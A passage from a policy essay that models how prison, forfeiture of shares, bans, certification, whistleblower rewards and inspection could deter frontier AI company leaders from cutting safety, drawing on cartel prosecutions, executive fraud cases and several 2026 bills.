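An unused law can still deter people, and some British bankers may have turned down risky deals because of this one. But the lack of prosecutions doesn't show whether bankers heeded the law or ignored it. A harm-triggered AI offence would have the same problem. Lawmakers might wait decades for the first case, and until then AI leaders would have no convictions from which to judge their chance of prison.

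### Would founders with billions respond in the same way?

Most of the executives in these studies had much less to gain than a frontier AI leader. Hammond told a government commission that the 30 people his office prosecuted in the 2005 fiscal year included 12 vice presidents, four presidents, one chief executive and six owners. A vice president who fixes prices can typically hope for a bonus or a promotion, and even a small chance of prison could outweigh that.

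The cartel figures give a rough idea of what it would take to deter a founder. Stephan cites an estimate that authorities may detect as few as 13% of cartels. If every detected cartel led to a conviction and 80% of the defendants went to prison, a participant would have about a 10% chance of serving the average two-year term. If each year in prison is valued at $2 million, the expected sanction is about $400,000. This would deter a manager who expected a $200,000 bonus. A 10% rise in an Anthropic co-founder's stake is worth $2 billion, or 5,000 times as much.

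That comparison understates the deterrent effect of prison, since a founder would pay far more than $2 million to avoid a year of it. Under the logarithmic model used earlier, a co-founder with $20 billion and 40 years to live would turn down the 10% rise if it carried a 19% chance of a two-year term. If the chance were 10%, the term would have to be a little under four years, well within the current maximum for price-fixing. But if the value of a free year were proportional to wealth, the term at a 10% chance would have to be about 35 years. We can't tell from the cartel record which model is right, because hardly any of the defendants had billions at stake.

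Price-fixing is also unusually easy to define. Competitors who secretly agree on prices have no legitimate reason to do so, and they know it. An AI leader who shortens a safety test can usually give a respectable reason, such as a rival's progress or the benefits of an earlier release. A cartel also fails if one large competitor refuses to join, but an AI company can take safety shortcuts without its rivals' agreement, and a rival's refusal to do the same may only make those shortcuts more profitable.

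A few founders with billions at stake have faced prison. Elizabeth Holmes once had a stake of about $4.5 billion in Theranos, whose blood tests didn't work as she claimed. In 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients, and the judge sentenced her to more than 11 years. Like Bankman-Fried, she went to prison after her company collapsed and her shares became worthless, so neither case shows how a founder would weigh prison against a stake that survives the crime. Changpeng Zhao's stake did survive, and he remained the largest shareholder in Binance after serving four months.

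## What would have to be added to prison for it to offset the stake?

A founder who serves a sentence and keeps a multibillion-dollar stake has, in effect, traded years of freedom for the stake. Lawmakers could make that trade less attractive by taking the stake too. They could also make conviction more likely or change what leaders own in the first place.

We can compare these measures using the earlier example with three outcomes, where the leader's stake is worth $28 billion if the company wins the AI race and nothing otherwise. Cutting safety raises the stake's average value from $5.6 billion to $7 billion.

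### Punishing the decision instead of the disaster

If a leader can go to prison only after a catastrophe, and the chance of conviction is then 30%, the prison term must be as bad as losing $233 billion to deter someone risk-neutral. Making it a crime to cut safety, whether or not a catastrophe follows, lowers this to $4.7 billion at the same chance of conviction. That is still far more than the $40 million equivalent of a 20-year sentence, based on the $2 million that two law professors assigned to each year a price-fixer spends in prison.

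A ban on "cutting safety" would be too vague for anyone to know what it covered. A law could instead list the tests required before release, which would make a violation easy to prove. But a leader could run every listed test and skip the unlisted one that would have found the danger, and the list would go out of date as models changed.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would let the Secretary of Commerce order a company to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Anyone who wilfully violated the order, or directed someone else to, could get up to 10 years in prison. Since the order would have to name the model and describe the restrictions, a leader who defied it couldn't easily claim to have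 misunderstood. But the crime would cover only dangers that officials had already found.

### Taking the stake

Forfeiture is a court order that takes away property connected with an offence. Suppose a conviction costs the leader the whole stake. With a 30% chance of conviction, cutting safety leaves the leader with an average of 70% × $7 billion = $4.9 billion, which is less than the $5.6 billion from being careful. Forfeiture deters the leader at any conviction chance above 20%, even if they don't mind prison at all.

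This result holds whether the leader values the last billion dollars as much as the first or hardly at all. Being careful gives the leader a 20% chance of ending up with $28 billion. Cutting safety raises the chance of winning to 25%, but a 30% chance of conviction lowers the chance of winning and keeping the stake to 17.5%. A leader who wants the $28 billion should therefore be careful.

The table shows how likely conviction must be to deter three kinds of leader, each with 40 years to live and $280 million outside the company. The penalty for conviction is 20 years in prison, loss of the stake, or both.

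| Leader | Prison only | Loss of stake only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, and finds 20 years in prison as bad as losing $1 billion | impossible | 20% | 17.5% |
| Logarithmic *u* | 7% | 20% | 6% |
| *u* levels off | 0.04% | 20% | 0.04% |

Forfeiture adds the most deterrence for the first leader, whom prison alone could never deter. It adds almost none for the third, who has little use for more money and a lot to lose by going to prison. Lawmakers don't know which kind of leader they face, so they have good reason to use both penalties.

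The 20% figure assumes that the court takes the whole stake. If it took only the $1.4 billion that the shortcut added, a leader with a 30% chance of conviction would still come out $980 million ahead on average. The figure also assumes that courts never convict careful leaders. If a careful leader had a 12.5% chance of wrongly losing the stake, being careful would be no better than cutting safety with a 30% chance of conviction.

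The most doubtful assumption is that prosecutors can convict a leader who has just won. Forfeiture works only if they can, because the stake is worthless in the other two outcomes. If winning brought enough political protection to halve the chance of conviction to 15%, cutting safety would be worth $5.95 billion and the leader would do it. Forfeiture is nearly useless if the crime is causing a catastrophe, because the catastrophe has already destroyed the stake.

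Forfeiture works better when the company would still be worth something after losing the race. If it would be worth $500 billion, a risk-neutral leader would be careful if the chance of conviction were above about 8%. That threshold is still more than three times the 2.4% chance of conviction in the earlier illustration of current law.

Federal racketeering law already lets American courts take an offender's entire interest in the business involved, not just the profits of the crime. Ferris Alexander, who owned a chain of adult bookstores and theaters, was sentenced to six years in prison and lost his whole business and almost $9 million over seven obscene items. In 1993 the Supreme Court told a lower court to consider whether the forfeiture was an unconstitutionally excessive fine. Five years later, in *United States v. Bajakajian*, it refused to let the government keep $357,144 that a traveler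 had failed to declare, because the penalty was grossly disproportionate to the offence. A leader who stood to lose $28 billion over a skipped test would make the same argument.

Becker's preference for fines over prison supports taking the stake first. *Deterred or Detained* (Miceli, 2009) explains that, in the standard model, courts should use fines up to the offender's whole wealth before they consider prison. But the model assumes an honest government. A government that could take Elon Musk's SpaceX shares would gain most of the votes in a company that launches government satellites, and might prosecute him for that reason. Requiring an independent trustee to sell the shares would reduce this danger but not remove it.

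Clawback is a milder measure that recovers pay an executive has already received, often without a criminal conviction. After Wells Fargo's staff opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't asked for, the bank's board took back about $69 million from its former chief executive, John Stumpf. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act lets regulators recover a chief executive's bonuses and share profits when misconduct leads a company to correct its accounts. In 2011, Maynard Jenkins of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto agreed to return $2.8 million under the act, although regulators had never accused him of taking part in the fraud. Clawback can therefore be much more certain than prison, but it can recover little of a founder's fortune because most founders' shares date from the start of the company and weren't given as pay.

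Taking the stake can also deter some leaders who don't want money for themselves. A co-founder who would give up 20 years of freedom to donate billions could still make the donation from prison, but not after a court had taken the shares. The law would have to cover shares that a leader gave away after the crime, as American forfeiture law often does. Losing the stake can mean losing power too. Musk's votes come with his shares, and an Anthropic co-founder who lost more than 98% of their ordinary shares would lose their say over the founders' special share. Sam Altman has no direct stake in OpenAI, so he would have nothing to forfeit.

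### Changing what leaders own

A lock-up makes executives wait before selling their shares. ExxonMobil, for example, has made its senior executives wait five years for half of each share award and ten years for the other half, even if they retire first.

In the example, a leader who sold all their shares while investors overestimated the company's chances could gain $2.8 billion from cutting safety. Deterring that leader with a 30% chance of prison would require a sentence as bad as losing $9.3 billion. A lock-up that bans selling until the race ends brings this back down only to $4.7 billion, because a catastrophe still costs the shareholder no more than losing to a rival. It also keeps the leader's fortune dependent on winning for longer. Its main advantage may be that a court could still seize the shares when a case ends years later.

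Another option is to pay leaders in something like company debt, which is worth a fixed amount unless the company fails. The Swiss bank UBS began doing this in 2013, paying bonuses in bonds that would become worthless if the bank's capital fell too low. Pensions are also a kind of debt that a company owes its executives, and Rangarajan Sundaram and David Yermack found in 2007 that chief executives with large pensions ran their companies more cautiously.

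Ordinary debt would backfire in the example because the company can repay it only by winning, so its holders would also gain from cutting safety. The money would have to be held outside the company, in an account that paid the leader unless there was a catastrophe. Suppose the leader exchanged part of the stake for an account of equal average value. Cutting safety makes a catastrophe only two percentage points more likely, so a risk-neutral leader would have to exchange about 93% of the stake before being careful paid better. Most of the improvement would come from owning fewer shares. If the account also paid nothing when an inspector discovered the safety cut, and the chance of discovery was 30%, exchanging 44% would be enough.

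Lock-ups and debt-like pay would have little effect on a leader who wants power or believes in a mission. They could even give a company false confidence that it had dealt with the problem.

### Making the leader sign

Leaders of listed companies already certify their accounts under threat of prison, and they could certify safety statements too. New York's cybersecurity rules for financial companies are a closer precedent than accounting. The top executive and the head of security must sign a statement each year saying either that the company complied or where it fell short.

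The law could require an AI leader to certify that the company had run the required tests, that its report included all the results, and that the leader had read any written objections from the safety staff. The last certification matters because Richard Scrushy escaped conviction by saying that his finance chiefs had deceived him. A leader who has certified reading a particular memo about a danger can't easily say that nobody mentioned it.

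The FRONTIER Act would require outside assessors to sign their reports on the largest companies, but it wouldn't ask the same of leaders. A developer that knowingly published a false safety report would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day. A leader who lied in a report to the government might still be guilty under the general law against lying to federal agencies.

Certification can work on people who don't care about money, because it puts their freedom and position at risk. But it doesn't stop a leader from honestly certifying the results of a weak test, so someone other than the company has to decide what counts as an adequate test.

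### Banning leaders from leading

Elizabeth Holmes lost control of Theranos before a jury convicted her. In March 2018 she settled civil fraud charges with the Securities and Exchange Commission by giving up her voting control, returning 18.9 million shares and accepting a ten-year ban on being an officer or director of a listed company. Musk accepted milder terms that year to settle charges over a tweet about taking Tesla private. He stepped down as chairman for three years but stayed on as chief executive.

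A ban is probably the best penalty for leaders who want power. The leader described earlier values a year in charge as much as three ordinary years of freedom and expects the race to end in five years. Under an immediate five-year ban, this leader would lose the equivalent of 10 ordinary years, two-thirds of what they would lose from five years in prison. A 30% chance of the ban is therefore an expected loss of three years. Since cutting safety adds only five percentage points to the chance of winning, that risk would deter this leader unless they would accept more than 60 years in prison to win.

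Regulators can often impose bans in civil cases, which require less proof than criminal cases. A ban also prevents the person from making another reckless decision in that role. In Miceli's model, offenders who weren't deterred the first time go on offending whenever they are free, so removing them prevents further offenses as well as deterring others. Removing an AI leader from the company would provide much of that added benefit without imprisonment.

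A founder who is banned from a company could still run it informally through loyal colleagues, so the ban has to cover votes and advice as well as job titles. Even then, it does little to deter a leader who only wants the mission to succeed and trusts a colleague to continue it. If the colleague is equally reckless, the public gains nothing from the ban either.

### Paying people to report

All these penalties require evidence, and most of it is inside the companies. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, argues that victims can't prove negligence when the relevant safety choices are hidden inside AI labs, so it proposes strict liability, which doesn't require that proof. A prosecutor seeking a prison sentence usually does have to prove fault, and needs someone inside the company to talk.

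In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) used interviews and news reports to study a random sample of 30 notable whistleblowers between 1978 and 2020. At least 90% were employees of the organization they reported, and at least 87% seemed to have moral motives. Money played a part in only 27% of cases, though rewards were rarely available. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation.

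The sample includes only people who came forward and succeeded, so it can't show what would have persuaded those who stayed silent. Beri and Baker still recommend rewards of 10–30% of the resulting penalty, the same range US financial regulators pay. The Securities and Exchange Commission gave one whistleblower nearly $279 million in 2023.

Large whistleblower rewards require large penalties. If a company is fined $1 million, the whistleblower gets at most $300,000. An engineer with $5 million in company shares would lose $500,000 if the report lowered the share price by 10%. A percentage of a leader's forfeited stake would be much more attractive, but 10% of a $28 billion stake is $2.8 billion, so the reward would need a cap to avoid tempting people to invent or provoke crimes.

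Congress has considered rewards for whistleblowers in a related area, the illegal export of AI chips. According to congress.wiki, the *Stop Stealing Our Chips Act* would set aside 10–30% of the fines for a fund that pays awards and running costs. The Congressional Record also includes an amendment from Senator Mike Rounds to create a whistleblower incentive program for export controls.

For AI safety, the main proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would make companies that retaliate owe double back pay and legal fees, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) notes that the bill doesn't penalize the company for the violation itself, and suggests adding fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue. A House discussion draft from June, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), also had a section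 against retaliation, but the FRONTIER Act that followed in July has none.

Employees who have signed an invalid non-disclosure agreement may stay silent because they don't know it is invalid. US financial regulators therefore treat imposing such an agreement as a violation in itself, and one case led to an $18 million penalty, according to Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try*.

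The earlier illustration put the chance of conviction at 2.4%. Suppose a certification law raises the chance that a crime covers the act from 40% to 100%, and the chance of proving guilt from 60% to 75%. The chance of conviction then rises to 7.5%. If whistleblowers also raise the chance that someone notices the act from 50% to 80%, the chance of conviction reaches 12%. That would deter the logarithmic leader in the table, but losing the stake wouldn't by itself deter anyone until the chance of conviction passed 20%. Prosecutors would also have to charge leaders twice as often, which would bring it to 24%.

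Raising the chance of punishment affects leaders whatever their goals, as long as they fear some part of the penalty. Whistleblowers with moral motives may be especially useful against a leader driven by a mission, since they often joined the company because of the same mission.

### When fear makes people look away

A leader can't go to prison for ignoring a danger that nobody at the company found, so severe penalties may discourage companies from looking. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) similarly argue that if strict regulations apply only to models with dangerous properties, developers have "perverse incentives" to avoid investigating or disclosing those properties. Less testing and disclosure would be a serious loss, because much of what the public knows about the dangers comes from developers' own tests.

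The same fear could stop people from writing down their doubts or reporting accidents. Aviation provides some evidence. In 2001 Denmark changed its law so that air traffic controllers could report most mistakes confidentially and without punishment. Its air traffic control service received 980 reports in the first year, up from about 15 the year before. Controllers were probably reporting mistakes they would previously have kept quiet about, rather than making more of them.

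The law could punish concealment more heavily than the original failure. In 2022, a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of hiding a data breach from federal investigators, not of letting it happen, but he got probation. If the law also required safety tests and made skipping them a crime, a leader would gain nothing by staying ignorant of what they would show.

Good records can also protect honest companies. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that thorough safety documentation could significantly reduce a nuclear operator's liability. The paper contrasts this with Japan before the Fukushima disaster, where officials and companies followed formal procedures while overlooking uncomfortable facts. But this offers little reassurance to a company that has done something wrong, since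 its records would help to convict it.

Those companies need a reason to confess. Lawmakers could spare their leaders from prison if the leaders report a violation before officials hear of it from someone else and within, say, 72 hours, the FRONTIER Act's deadline for reporting serious incidents. Leaders should still have to give up any gain from the violation. Otherwise, a leader could skip a test, release the model, report the violation before the deadline and benefit from the higher share price.

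The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would instead shield developers that publish a safety protocol and a transparency report from liability for catastrophic harm, unless they cause it intentionally or recklessly. This would reward publishing plans in advance, which is less valuable than admitting that a plan has failed, and remove the financial penalty for ordinary carelessness.

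Prison could also drive careful people out of leadership. The founders least afraid of a conviction may be those surest that their models are safe, and they would take over as others left. There is no direct evidence on this from AI companies. James Linck, Jeffry Netter and Tina Yang found that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, insurance premiums for directors and officers more than doubled, but boards became larger and more independent. So companies could still find people to take the risk, but they had to pay more. Board members faced a much smaller threat than 20 years in prison, though.

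Companies might respond by moving abroad. The FRONTIER Act would make this less useful by covering models available in American commerce, wherever the developer has its headquarters, so a company would have to give up its American customers to escape the law. But a leader who lived in a country that refused to extradite them could escape prison, though not a ban on selling the model.

### Inspecting companies before harm

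Many people think it is a mistake to rely on punishment at all when a single failure could be catastrophic. Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that liability is the wrong tool for preventing large-scale risks, and that AI needs regulators like those that approve aircraft and medicines. Developers would have to show that the most dangerous systems were safe and controllable before building them. A regulator who can stop a release doesn't need to know whether a leader wants money or power, or how much they fear prison.

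Ball and Ramakrishnan would have regulators supervise the whole company, as they do with banks, instead of approving one model at a time. They point out that some dangers, such as a company failing to notice an employee sabotaging its systems, have nothing to do with a particular model. Their sample rule would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

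Several 2026 bills contain versions of this. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would need a licensed outside assessor to report on them at least every six months. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their most advanced models, with penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action*. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes another bill, which would require developers to register their models and give the National Security Agency access for testing, or pay at least $100,000 a day. OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal oversight in June, and *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines it clause by clause. But the industry has objected to the audits and data-sharing in the June draft, the Washington Examiner's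 *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports.

Daily fines are small compared with the stakes. In the example, cutting safety raises the company's average value by $100 billion, and the leader's 1.4% share of that is $1.4 billion. A penalty of $20 million a day would take a year to reach $7.3 billion, and the leader's share of that would be about $100 million. A leader might reasonably treat the fine as a business expense. This is the main argument for backing inspectors with a personal penalty, as the FRONTIER Act does for anyone who defies an emergency order. The Sanders–Casar bill similarly combines federal approval before deployment with possible prison terms, according to Cappelletti.

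Inspectors also depend on what companies tell them. The Federal Aviation Administration, one of the regulators Aguirre takes as a model, approved Boeing's 737 MAX without understanding how powerful its new flight-control software had become. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the regulator, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. Prosecutors charged only one person, the former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. No senior executive had signed a statement about the software for which they could have gone to prison.
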